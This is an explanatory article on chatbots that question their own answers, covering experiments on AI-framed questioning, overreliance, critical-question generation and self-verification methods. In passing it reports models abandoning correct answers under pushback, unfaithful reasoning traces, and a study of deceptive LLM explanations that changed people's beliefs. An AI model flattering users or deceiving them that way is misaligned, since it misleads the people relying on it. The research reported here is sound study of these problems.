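# Chatbots that question their own reasoning, and whether this exposes unsound answers

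## What it means for a chatbot to question its own answer

A self-questioning explanation is a chatbot's answer accompanied by the chatbot's own questions about its reasoning. The questions are meant to make the reader check whether the conclusion follows. Readers easily skip that check because a chatbot's prose sounds confident whether or not the logic holds. In *A chatbot that asks questions could help you spot when it makes no sense*, the journalist Heikkilä described chatbots that write like people but often present falsehoods as facts and contradict their own logic.

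Take the claim that video games cause aggression in the real world, because one gamer stabbed another after losing at the shooting game Counter-Strike. A system could show this to a reader in three ways:

- With no comment. The reader gets the claim and the reason for it, and judges them unaided.
- With a stated explanation of the flaw: "This doesn't follow. It draws a conclusion about players in general from what one player did."
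- With a question: "One player was aggressive. Does it follow that anyone who plays will be?"

AI-framed questioning means presenting an AI's assessment of an argument as a question instead of a statement. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) named the technique in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* and tested it at MIT with a system whose assessments were always correct. The explanation and the question carry the same information, but a reader can accept the explanation's verdict without thinking about the argument, and has to work out from the question that the answer is no. The question is shortened from one in Business Digest's summary of the experiment, *Don't believe everything AI tells you!*

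With AI-framed questioning, a system can question an argument from any source. A self-questioning explanation is harder because the system has to find fault with an argument it has just produced.

### Right answers, bad arguments

A large language model (a "model" from here on) is a program that learns from text and produces its answer word by word. A chatbot is a model with a conversational interface. Before the final answer, many models write out intermediate reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought or the reasoning trace. The argument in the trace may differ from the one in the answer that the user reads.

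Either argument can fail by being invalid or by having a false premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A valid argument can therefore still have a false conclusion if a premise is false. For example, if all toasters are gold, and everything gold is a time machine, then all toasters are time machines. This argument is valid, but its premises and conclusion are false.

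The opposite case, a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning, is more awkward for anyone checking a chatbot. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of how AI tutors analyse pupils' reasoning, gives an example from school arithmetic. Asked for (−8) − (−5), some pupils reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the numbers are negative, so the answer is −3, which is correct. The same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the right answer is 3. A teacher who asked the pupil to try this second sum would expose the faulty rule. In the study, two types of question accounted for 71% of the cases in which a correct answer concealed a misconception. In both types, a common mistake happened to give the right answer with the particular numbers used.

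A model can also reach a correct answer through unsound reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a completely wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives x = 73, which is correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but ended in the right answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two of them, which suggests that many errors in a trace do not undermine its conclusion. One of the two concerned whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The argument for "lowers" relied on a fall in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The answer was still correct because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency. When an argument does fail like this, knowing the correct answer does not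 help a checker find the failure, because the final answer is right.

The argument about the gamer is invalid because the stabbing may well have happened and the general claim could still be false. The claim could also be true, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that a flaw in one argument for a conclusion is not a reason to reject the conclusion.

Strict validity is too demanding a standard for most chatbot answers, which offer evidence rather than proof. For these answers, "follows" has to mean that the premises give the conclusion enough support. How much support is enough is a matter of judgement, so two competent people may disagree about whether a given answer is unsound.

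### Four kinds of question

Questions appear at several points in a conversation with a chatbot, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one kind for evidence about another.

The question about the gamer tests an answer, and the system shows that question to the user. Self-questioning explanations consist of questions like this one. The other kinds of question matter mainly because people confuse them with this kind.

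A model may also ask itself questions while it reasons. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) used a model as a judge to count how often reasoning traces pose a question and then resolve it, along with other habits of dialogue such as switching between viewpoints. Two models built for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, showed these habits far more often than models that had only learned to follow instructions, whose size (8 to 671 billion parameters) made little difference. The user may never see these questions, and the model usually goes on to settle them in the trace. But a system can take a doubt from the trace, or have the model question itself for this purpose, and present the result to the user as an open question.

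A chatbot asks clarifying questions before it answers, to find out what the user wants. These questions have no right or wrong answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied them in everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock, where the assistant needed to know whether the user would install it themselves. Zheng and colleagues explicitly distinguish these questions from the reasoning questions that Danry's group used. In their experiment with 180 people, those who had first answered clarifying questions spent less time examining the assistant's response and more often accepted it unchanged, including its mistakes. Designers who add clarifying questions to a chatbot to encourage scrutiny could therefore reduce it.

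Finally, the user can question the model. The simplest way is to ask "Are you sure?", which can do harm. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested models with eight rounds of pushback that contained no new evidence. In one exchange about tonsillar tissue, Qwen3-32B was asked "Are you sure?" once, worked through the problem again, reached the correct option C in its trace, and then answered D. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) used a gentler form, in which people asked a conversational system about an AI's scoring of applicants and it responded with further explanations. In both forms the user has to decide what to ask, and someone who hasn't noticed that the argument about the gamer generalises from one case is unlikely to ask about it.

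### Faithful, plausible, useful

Even when a chatbot asks a good question about its answer, the question may not tell the user how the model got that answer. Researchers distinguish between faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation or question reflects the computation that produced the answer, and plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned that the demand for friendly interfaces was making models' accounts of themselves more plausible, and possibly less faithful.

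A question can be useful even if it isn't faithful to how the model produced its answer. "Does it follow that anyone who plays will be aggressive?" exposes the gap in the argument even if the model never used the stabbing to reach its claim, and produced the claim because similar sentences were common in its training text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that people treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate, which are valuable because they reveal assumptions and alternatives.

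A question can also be faithful but useless. If the claim about games came from word associations, a faithful question would ask how strong those associations are, and perhaps which internal features carry them. Few readers could answer it, and answering it wouldn't tell them whether games cause aggression. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same point about explanations, which can accurately describe a model's decision process but be too technical to act on.

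The same paper also holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is in tension with the advice to treat explanations as arguments whatever their origin. The two positions are easier to reconcile when we consider what the user is acting on. A user who checks the argument itself doesn't need it to be faithful, but an auditor who reads the chatbot's question as a report ("the model relied on this one case, so removing the case will change its answer") needs it to be highly faithful. Careful reading doesn't make up for a lack of faithfulness. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people tried to identify which steps of a model's reasoning depended on which, and were right 29% of the time, barely better than chance.

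Plausibility is a poor guide to usefulness. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether various explanations had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to explanations generated independently of the model's reasoning, and the lowest to the reasoning traces, which they found helpful 56.5% of the time. The better an explanation was at persuading people that an answer was correct, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. A chatbot's sensible-looking question about its own answer could have the same effect if users take it as a sign that someone has already checked the answer.

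### Counting catches and false alarms

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. A chatbot that made its users doubt everything would eliminate overreliance but be useless, so measuring overreliance alone encourages bad design. An evaluation needs both the hit rate, which is the share of unsound answers that users flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound answers that they flag.

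Here are invented counts for a user who reads 100 answers, 40 of them unsound:

| | Unsound answers | Sound answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| User flags the answer | 28 | 12 |
| User accepts the answer | 12 | 48 |
| Total | 40 | 60 |

The hit rate is 28/40, or 70%, and the false-alarm rate is 12/60, or 20%. The 12 unsound answers that the user accepted are cases of overreliance if their conclusions were also wrong. But some of them might have true conclusions, like the pupil's −3, in which case the user has accepted a bad argument without ending up with a false belief. Evaluators have to state whether they are counting accepted bad arguments or accepted false conclusions.

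Suppose a second user reads the same answers with a chatbot that attaches a worrying question to every one. This user flags 36 of the unsound answers and 54 of the sound ones. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate have both risen to 90%, so this user is no better at telling sound answers from unsound ones than someone who flags 90% of answers at random. The second user has judged 42 answers correctly, compared with the first user's 76.

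Some experiments already measure how people respond to correct and incorrect advice separately. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people logic problems from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. It measured how often they agreed with the correct advice and how often they recovered from the incorrect advice.

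### From a flaw to a better judgement

For a question to save a user from a bad answer, the system has to find the flaw, the question has to point to it, the user has to notice it, and the user then has to reject or correct the answer. Each step depends on the ones before, so the chance of the whole sequence is a product:

P(success) = P(find) × P(point, given find) × P(notice, given point) × P(act, given notice)

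If every factor is 0.8, the product is about 0.41, so a system that is quite good at everything still helps with fewer than half of its unsound answers. Users may catch some of the others alone, so this figure covers only the answers that the question helps them catch. An experiment with an always-correct system sets the first factor to 1, which raises the product to 0.51. If the model finds only four in ten of its own flaws and the other factors stay at 0.8, the product is 0.20, and better wording cannot raise it above 0.4.

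A chatbot can find a flaw and still fail to ask an on-target question, meaning one that bears on the flaw the answer contains. "Did the stabbing really happen?" is a reasonable question about the gamer, and it tests a premise, but the flaw is elsewhere. A user who looks up the news story and finds it accurate may become more convinced of the answer.

Flaws in an answer can be hard to notice. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues gave 21 people three answers each: one correct, one with a planted factual error, and one that broke a requirement the user had stated. Six people identified the broken requirement, and only one identified the factual error. The sample was tiny, but Zheng and colleagues dropped factual errors from their main experiment because so few people caught them. A pointed question should help more people notice such flaws, provided that they stop to think about it. In *Augmenting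 Intuition*, Danry and Maes (2026) concede that prompts to reflect take effort, interrupt the user's work, and depend on the user's willingness to think.

The user's last step is to decide what to do with the answer, and discarding it isn't always right. The pupil should keep −3 but replace the rule. The reader of the claim about games should stop counting the stabbing as support and look for better evidence, such as a comparison of many players with many non-players. It would be a new mistake to conclude that games are harmless, because a failed argument for a claim isn't evidence against it.

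## What users noticed when an always-correct system asked instead of told

The 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues is the main evidence that people judge arguments better when an AI asks than when it tells. In it, 204 people decided whether statements about socially divisive subjects were logically valid. They received no feedback in one condition, what the abstract calls a causal explanation (the AI's assessment and the reason for it) in another, and the information behind the assessment turned into a question in the third. The system was always correct, so nobody saw a mistaken explanation or a question about a flaw that wasn't there. The experiment tested only whether people notice a flaw that a system has pointed to, and whether they then judge the argument correctly.

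Flawed reasoning is harder to spot on divisive subjects, because someone who already agrees with a conclusion may accept a bad step towards it. According to the abstract, people's reasoning fails because of personal biases and limited mental resources.

People recognised flawed statements more accurately when the system asked questions than when it gave explanations or no feedback. Danry and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but their abstract doesn't give its size. A statistically significant difference can be a few percentage points or thirty, so a designer can't use this result to predict how many more errors users will catch.

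Surprisingly, people did worse with explanations than with questions. The AI's verdict was always right, so anyone who adopted it every time would have judged every statement correctly. Some people must therefore have seen a correct explanation and still given the wrong answer, perhaps because they skimmed it or disagreed with it. In either case, they relied on the explanations too little. The experiment couldn't test whether questions reduce overreliance on an AI's feedback, because none of the feedback was wrong.

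### The Equality Bill example

Microsoft's design guide *AI-framed questioning* reproduces a screen that participants saw. It shows the claim that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill "ended up being repealed". Below the claim, the system asks whether one British bill's failure to produce equality of opportunity means that other government actions couldn't produce it either.

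The question already contains most of the diagnosis, so the reader hardly has to search for the flaw. The words "one bill" show that the evidence is a single case, and "other government actions" shows how broad the conclusion is. "Does it follow" directs attention to the step between them, and away from the tempting question of whether governments ought to pursue equality at all. The reader has to supply only the verdict that an explanation would add, which is that the argument is invalid because it generalises from one bill to everything a government might do.

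The experiment's result applies to leading questions like this one. A general prompt such as "Is this argument logical?" would be far easier to build, but readers would have to find any flaw on their own, and the result gives no reason to expect the same benefit.

The question also changes the argument slightly. The statement is about repeal, while the question is about a bill that didn't lead to equality of opportunity. A new government can repeal a law that works, and an ineffective law can stay in force for decades, so inferring failure from repeal is a second gap in the argument, which the question doesn't address.

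The premise is false as well. The Equality Act 2010, the law that came out of the Bill, received Royal Assent in April of that year, according to a Government Equalities Office memorandum. Members of Parliament were still debating its effect on people's daily lives in September 2025, according to a Westminster Brief transcript. The system's feedback was still correct, because the participants' task was to judge validity. But a reader could answer the question perfectly and come away believing that Britain had repealed the Act. The question's opening "if" makes this more likely, because the reader is meant to take the Bill's failure for granted.

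"Always correct" therefore means only that the system here was right about whether the conclusion followed. Chatbot users also need true premises, and asking "Did Britain repeal it?" would expose a false premise that the published question does not address.

### Whose reasoning the system questioned

Accounts of the experiment differ on where the statements came from. Heikkilä, writing for MIT Technology Review, attributed them to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and described participants checking "the AI's logic". In their abstract, Danry and colleagues don't identify who or what wrote the statements, and they mention AI only as the source of the feedback.

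Both accounts can be true, since a model could have written the statements while the researchers made sure that the feedback was right. Heikkilä's wording could give the impression that a chatbot wrote an argument, found a weakness in it and asked the reader about it, but neither account describes this. Because the researchers guaranteed by design that the feedback was correct, the experiment tested the effect of well-aimed questions, whoever wrote the arguments, and provides no evidence that a model can identify and question the weak points in its own answer.

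Who wrote the statements affects how well the result carries over to chatbots. If GPT-3 wrote them, their flaws at least came from a model. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and its successors probably make fewer errors as plain as a leap from one bill to all government action. The two statements that writers have quoted from the experiment, about the gamer and the Equality Bill, are also each only two sentences long. In a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs, the reader has to work out which step a question refers to before judging whether that step holds.

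Danry's MIT thesis, *AI Enhanced Reasoning* (2023), which covers the same work, treats developing logic-checking systems and experimenting with AI-framed questioning as separate topics, and warns of overreliance on such tools. A working product needs both the checking and the questioning, and a failure in the checking changes what the user sees. The thesis also covers deceptive explanations, which Danry later studied with 589 people in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025).

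Microsoft's guide goes further than the experiment supports. It recommends placing questions beside generative AI output to show users how well the system performs, and cites Danry and colleagues as evidence that questions help people spot fallacies. A question about a flaw in the output would show the user that the system had failed. But if the same model writes both the output and the question, and doesn't detect the flaw, the user will see a question about something else or no question, and may overrate the output. Microsoft does warn that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them in context with the people who will use the system.

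### Sharper readers or more suspicious ones

The published gain is only for spotting flawed statements. Neither the abstract nor MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, gives a result for valid statements, so readers can't tell whether users also mistook more of those for flawed ones.

Questions may make users suspicious even of valid reasoning, because in ordinary conversation people tend to ask "Does it follow that...?" when they think the answer is no. For example, every Act of Parliament needs Royal Assent and the Equality Act is an Act of Parliament, so the Equality Act needed Royal Assent. A system could question this valid argument by asking, "If every Act needs Royal Assent, does it follow that this one did?" The answer is yes, but the form of the question suggests no. A user who always answered no would do very well on flawed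 statements and badly on valid ones.

The project page, which gives the number of participants as 210, also reports that questions increased people's desire to verify information with additional sources and their need for information before they made up their minds. For the Equality Bill, this would be an excellent reaction, because a quick search would show that the Act is still in force. But people would also react this way if the questions had made them generally distrustful, and people who say they want to check a source don't always check it.

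Later work on other tasks suggests that the worry is reasonable. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared a method for prompting critical thinking with established ways of presenting AI advice, including ordinary explanations. The method was particularly effective at reducing overreliance, but it could also increase under-reliance, where people reject the AI when it is right. People also found it more mentally demanding, and it helped some groups more than others. The participants were making decisions with an AI's help, not judging two-sentence arguments, so these findings can't fill in the missing result for valid statements, but they make it unsafe to assume that result was harmless.

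### A browser extension that marks fallacies and asks about them

Some of the same tension appears in *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025), which describes a browser extension for reading online comments. The extension uses a large language model to highlight passages it flags as fallacious, and readers can hover over a highlight to see why. It also suggests search queries, summarizes the web results for each, and poses questions that challenge the passage, which readers can answer and vote on.

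Unlike the MIT system, this extension makes mistakes. Its model's average accuracy at detecting fallacies was 84%, a figure the extension shows its users. That average doesn't distinguish missed fallacies from false alarms.

Lim and colleagues had 18 people use the extension in an online forum, then interviewed them. People became more attentive to the comments and more cynical about them. They found some of the questions thought-provoking and said these widened their perspective. Some disliked the tool because it didn't suit their reasons for being on the forum or their way of thinking. Participants noticed misses and inaccuracies, and the researchers raise the possibility of information overload, overreliance on the extension, and an "implied truth effect", in which readers trust a comment more because the tool has not marked it. This last risk also applies to self-questioning explanations,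 because if a chatbot attaches questions to some of its answers, users may conclude that the others have passed a check.

The extension both tells users things and asks them questions, so this study can't isolate the effect of the questions. Its designers did keep the AI from judging whether a comment is true. They cite an earlier study in which users adopted an AI's incorrect credibility labels even when their own judgement had been right. That failure can't occur in an experiment where the system is always correct.

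Before building the extension, Lim and colleagues also tried general instruction. Twelve students read a Reddit thread, studied five slides about weak arguments and the misuse of persuasion, and read the thread again. Only three changed their position, each by one point on a seven-point scale, and none changed sides. The students may still have noticed the flaws, because a person can find an argument for their view worthless and keep the view.

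### Evidence without a verdict

A system can also give people evidence without asking them anything or telling them what to conclude. Baiyere, Bauer, Constantiou and Hardt tested what they call discursive evidence, which is information relevant to a news claim, given without a verdict on whether the claim is true. According to Smith School of Business' *Can This New Way to Fight Misinformation Work?*, more than 1,000 people evaluated 22 true and false claims in their experiments. Some people judged the claims unaided, and others received evidence selected from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

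When the evidence was clear, relevant and helpful, people were six to seven percentage points better at telling true claims from false ones, or one or two more correct judgements out of 22. The improvement held for politically charged claims that contradicted what people already believed. Irrelevant or weakly related evidence made people more doubtful. If questions work in a similar way, an off-target question could make the reader doubt a good answer.

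People's state of mind when they read the evidence also mattered. Some first unscrambled words related to truth and deception, a small exercise meant to make them think critically. After the exercise, even lower-quality evidence generated by a program became substantially more effective. The Smith School of Business account is unclear about whether good evidence was enough on its own. It attributes the gain of six to seven points to good evidence, but then states that neither good evidence nor the exercise was enough without the other.

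These experiments suggest another reason why questions might have beaten explanations at MIT. Baiyere and his co-workers expected discursive evidence to work because it leaves the decision to the reader. People who feel that someone is challenging their beliefs often defend them more stubbornly, which psychologists call reactance. Explaining why a statement about a divisive subject is illogical could provoke this reaction, while a question might not. Danry and colleagues instead suggest that a question makes people think actively and gives their reasoning a structure. If questions work by avoiding reactance, they should lose most of their advantage on subjects that nobody feels strongly about, such as which smart lock to buy, but the advantage should remain if they work by making people think. The MIT experiment used only divisive statements, so it can't show which account is right.

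### What later studies add

The 2023 experiment appears to have no published replication, and later work tends to build on its result rather than retest it. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), which concerns chatbots for essay writers, cites the finding as support for using questions to engage people's reasoning. It adds that the role of such questions in sustained writing and revision needs further study.

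Several recent studies test questions from an AI but measure other outcomes. The closest to a test of unaided judgement is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), which followed people over four weeks and measured how well they detected fake news before the AI helped them. Guided questions from the AI correlated with better unaided detection (0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Detection was worse when the AI gave away the answer at the start of conversations (−0.31) or cross-checked claims for the user (−0.35).

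The apparent advantage of asking over telling could arise because an AI puts guided questions to people who are already reasoning well and gives the answer to people who are struggling. The categories also overlap. Guided questions and cross-checking each appeared with 40 people, or 83% of the group, so most people must have encountered both. Overall, the study concluded that the conversations reduced belief in misinformation but did not build any lasting skill at detecting it.

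*Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two experiments on opinions about contentious American policies, with 5,000 participants in all. In one of them, an AI prompted people to spell out the arguments for their position. This moderated extreme views on a form of gun regulation more than reflective writing or AI help with emotions or grammar did. But people may soften a view because explaining it was tiring, not because they noticed a gap in their argument. A person with a well-supported strong view also has no reason to soften it.

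Research on office work focuses on critical thinking in general. *It makes you think* (2025) argues that "provocations" help to restore critical thinking when people work with AI. It assumes that people hand effortful reasoning over to technology and are unwilling to make the mental effort that deliberate thought requires. This reluctance is also a reason to be cautious about the MIT result. Participants in an experiment on logical validity know that their task is to judge the logic, while an office worker who wants a finished document can skip a question as easily as an explanation.

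Researchers can collect people's impressions of a chatbot more easily than they can test people's judgement. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) presents a chatbot that teaches people about fallacies through Socratic questioning, in which a teacher leads a learner to a conclusion by asking a series of questions. Its questionnaires ask, for example, which of two chatbots challenged people more with counterarguments and questions about assumptions, and whether people learned anything about proving validity. The answers can show that a chatbot felt challenging, but to find out whether people caught more flaws, researchers have to give them arguments to judge, as the MIT group did.

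*Critical Inker* (2026), a writing assistant, is the closest in design to the MIT technique, but its assessment comes from a language model and isn't guaranteed to be correct. The model first analyses the argument in a user's essay and lists the steps it classifies as invalid, starting with the most serious. A second set of instructions then tells the model to use that diagnosis to ask questions until the writer realises what the flaw is. If the analysis is wrong, the questions will lead the writer towards a flaw that doesn't exist.

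## How to turn an answer's reasoning into questions

Researchers have published four procedures that a builder could adapt to turn the reasoning in a chatbot's answer into questions worth showing the user. Some are designed to help people read critically, while others make a model correct or improve itself with no user involved. None of the studies measured whether users caught more unsound answers, so they are evidence only about how to make the questions.

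The Equality Bill argument from the MIT experiment is a useful test case because it goes wrong in three places. Suppose that a chatbot gives it as an answer. With the unstated middle step written out, the argument runs:

1. Britain repealed its 2010 Equality Bill.
2. So the Bill failed to bring about equality of opportunity.
3. So no government action can bring about equality of opportunity.

The first statement is false, and the leaps to the second and third are both unjustified.

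### Critical questions for each type of argument

Argumentation theorists sort everyday arguments into types, called "schemes". Each scheme comes with critical questions for testing whether an argument of that type holds up. The standard reference is *Argumentation Schemes* (2008) by Douglas Walton, Christopher Reed and Fabrizio Macagno.

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) illustrates the idea with arguments about sunscreen. If someone went without sunscreen yesterday, came to no harm, and concludes that you don't need it today, they are arguing from analogy. The critical questions are about whether the two cases are alike, such as whether the weather will be similar and whether your skin is like theirs. If someone says you don't need sunscreen because Dr Smith says so, they are arguing from expert opinion, and the questions are whether Dr Smith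 is an expert on skin, whether other experts agree, and what exactly Dr Smith said.

To use this in a chatbot, a builder needs the answer and a list of schemes, each with a definition and question templates. The model identifies the scheme, fills in its premises and conclusion, and adapts the template questions. A second prompt then picks the best ones. The first prompt could read:

> Here is an answer, followed by a list of argument types with standard questions for each. Decide which type the answer uses. Write out its premises, including unstated ones, and its conclusion. Then adapt the standard questions for that type to this argument. Don't bring in any person, event or idea that the answer doesn't mention.

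The Equality Bill argument uses an example to support a general claim, so an obvious critical question is whether the example is typical. For this answer, the model could ask "Is one British law typical of everything a government could do?", which exposes the leap from one bill to all government action. If the model mistook the argument for an analogy, it might instead ask how much Britain has changed since 2010, which would not show the user the flaw.

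#### How well models write critical questions

The best measurements come from a contest at the 2025 ArgMining workshop, described in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen teams built systems that wrote three questions about each of 34 contributions to real debates. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text, and as unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to challenge anything. Invalid questions included those that were based on a misreading of the text, introduced new concepts, or were general enough to fit any text.

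The winning system scored 67.6, meaning 69 of its 102 questions were useful. The next three scored between 58.8 and 62.7, and the lowest score was 38.2. The organisers' baselines simply prompted a model to write useful questions. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, scored 52.9 and a Qwen model with 72 billion scored 44.1, so a larger model didn't guarantee better questions. The test texts were harder than most. Only 43% of the organisers' reference questions for them were useful, compared with 61% across the full collection of almost 5,000.

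The score of 67.6 doesn't show what share of the flaws the system found, because a question can be useful by the contest's definition and still miss the worst flaw in an argument. People can also ask useful questions about sound arguments. The systems were questioning other people's arguments, which may be easier than questioning their own. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well score higher.

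The winning team's paper, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), describes prompts that give the model the role of a critical judge, define critical questions and schemes, and supply the schemes present in the text with their templates. The system wrote eight candidate questions per text, four with the schemes and four without, then used another prompt to choose three. The team used both methods because schemes made the questions better but also more alike.

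*DayDreamer at CQs-Gen 2025* (Zhou, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan, 2025) describes a system that stayed closer to the theory. It filled in the template of the relevant scheme, wrote questions from the completed argument, and ranked them. The system came fourth with a score of 58.8, and its questions were among the least varied in the contest. Another team dropped schemes from its final system after finding that they made the questions rigid and did not improve the results.

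Choosing among the candidate questions is difficult. Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked models to label individual questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid. Agreement with human labels never rose above 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Matching each new question to a similar one that people had already labelled worked much better (0.57), but a chatbot in use has no labelled questions for the answer it has just written. Even so, every contest team that added a selection or ranking step reported that it helped. This may be because picking the best three of eight questions is easier than deciding whether a single question is good.

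#### Generic questions and questions that take the wrong side

*Critical Questions Generation* (2024), an earlier paper by Calvo Figueras and Agerri, lists the typical failures: questions that bring in new concepts, attack a position the speaker doesn't hold, or could apply to any argument.

In one text from the contest, Hillary Clinton says she stopped supporting a trade agreement once she saw its terms, but she doesn't name the agreement. Many systems made up a name. In another, a debate moderator accuses Donald Trump of repeating a falsehood for years, and many systems wrote questions for Trump that took the moderator's side. A chatbot could make the same mistake with its own answer by asking "Why do laws like the Equality Bill keep failing?" The question sounds critical, but a user who answers it has accepted the argument.

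Sample questions in the prompt can make a chatbot's questions generic. Colbert and Wang (2025), in *Fairness in Formative AI*, tested a chatbot that asks American high-school students about their research projects. Its prompt specified five kinds of question, such as an evidence question and a reflection question, with examples. The chatbot produced 2,350 questions from 470 pieces of synthetic student work, but only 1,062 were distinct, and some closely matched the examples. The repetition wasn't entirely a fault, because the designers wanted some standardisation. A builder can count distinct questions across a few hundred answers in minutes, and a low count suggests that the chatbot is ignoring the content of the answers.

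#### Castagna's eight fixed questions

*Critical-Questions-of-Thought* (Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons, 2024) uses critical questions to improve a model's answer before the user sees it. It applies eight fixed questions, such as whether evidence supports the premises and whether the logical connections are valid, without first identifying the type of argument. The questions are based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of the parts that arguments share, chiefly the data, the claim, and the "warrant" that connects them.

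The model first writes a plan for its answer, divided into premises and conclusions, and then applies the eight questions to the plan. If at least seven of the replies are positive, it writes the answer. Otherwise it starts again with a new plan. After five attempts the pass mark drops to five out of eight, and after ten the model uses its latest plan whatever the replies.

Castagna and colleagues tried this with five models on 20 reasoning and 20 mathematics questions, with GPT-4o marking the answers out of ten. Scores were about 5% higher than with ordinary prompting or an instruction to think step by step. They also tested planning without the critical questions, using two models on both subjects, and overall the plan alone accounted for about half of the improvement. On the reasoning questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 8.05 unaided, 8.3 with only a plan, and 8.4 with a plan and critical questions.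 Flawed plans sometimes passed the test, especially with weaker models.

The eight questions are too general to make good self-questioning explanations. For example, "Are the logical connections valid?" would count as invalid under the contest's rules because it could be asked about any text.

### Checking claims without sight of the draft

Verification questions test whether the facts in an answer are true. The approach goes back to Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Hallucinations are plausible but false statements, and the method is meant to remove them from an answer before the user reads it. Its most thorough version has five steps:

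1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the draft's factual claims.
3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft.
4. It compares each new answer with the draft and marks the claim as consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent.
5. It rewrites the draft to fit the results.

The method hides the draft in step 3 because a model tends to repeat mistakes in the text it is given. For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked only where she was born.

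Dhuliawala and colleagues had Llama 65B, an open model from Meta, list people of a given profession born in a given city. Only about 17% of the names were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. In short biographies, the score for factual accuracy rose from 55.9 without verification to 60.8 when the model wrote and answered its questions with the draft in view, 63.7 when it answered them without the draft, and 71.4 when it also compared the answers explicitly.

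The method also removed some correct material. In the version that worked best on the lists of people, the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. The second reduction is more than a third of the correct names, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call it relatively small. A self-questioning explanation would do less damage, because a chatbot that questions a true claim leaves it in place for the user to check, although the false alarm would take up some of the user's time.

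A builder who wants questions for the user can stop after step 4 and ask about any claim that failed the comparison. The inputs are the draft and a source of facts, which in the original method is the model's own memory. The prompt for step 2 could read:

> List the statements in this answer that someone could look up. For each, write a question that asks for the fact without revealing what the answer says about it.

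For the Equality Bill answer, a suitable question is "What happened to Britain's 2010 Equality Bill?" If the model replies from a fresh prompt that the Bill became the Equality Act, which is still in force, its reply will contradict the original answer. The chatbot can then expose the false claim by asking the user, "This answer depends on Britain having repealed the Equality Bill. Did it?" But if Britain really had repealed the Bill, the procedure would have found nothing wrong with the argument. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only directly stated facts, and that errors can also occur in reasoning steps.

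The instruction not to reveal the claim matters because models tend to agree with an answer suggested in the question. ChatGPT answered 29 July 1957 when asked for the former Japanese prime minister Fumio Kishida's date of birth, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July. On lists drawn from Wikipedia categories, precision (the share of listed items that were correct) was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. A chatbot can still ask the user a yes/no question, as long as it has used an open one for its own check.

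The original prompt for rewriting the draft introduces the model's own verification answers with the words "From another source". This may encourage the model to take the answers seriously, but users shouldn't see these words, because they would believe that someone else had checked the facts.

Verification fails when the model recalls the same wrong information both times, because the comparison finds no contradiction. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection, particularly for engineering, where answers depend on detailed information that changes often. It combines verification with retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model. Dhuliawala and colleagues had suggested the same extension. In their tests, Perplexity, a search-based product,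 did better than their method on very rare facts.

Chain-of-Verification has since become a standard reference point. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) groups it with retrieval and a technique that changes how the model chooses each word. In related work, a second model cross-examines the first. Retrieval is the most valuable addition to a self-questioning explanation because the user can then open any document that contradicts the answer.

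### "What if this step is wrong?"

A counterfactual question supposes that one step of an argument is mistaken and asks what would follow. In *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models*, Parab (2026) uses such questions to train models on mathematics. The model first solves a problem step by step. A second prompt instructs it to find the earliest step likely to be wrong and describe how the reasoning would change. The model then solves the problem again using this criticism.

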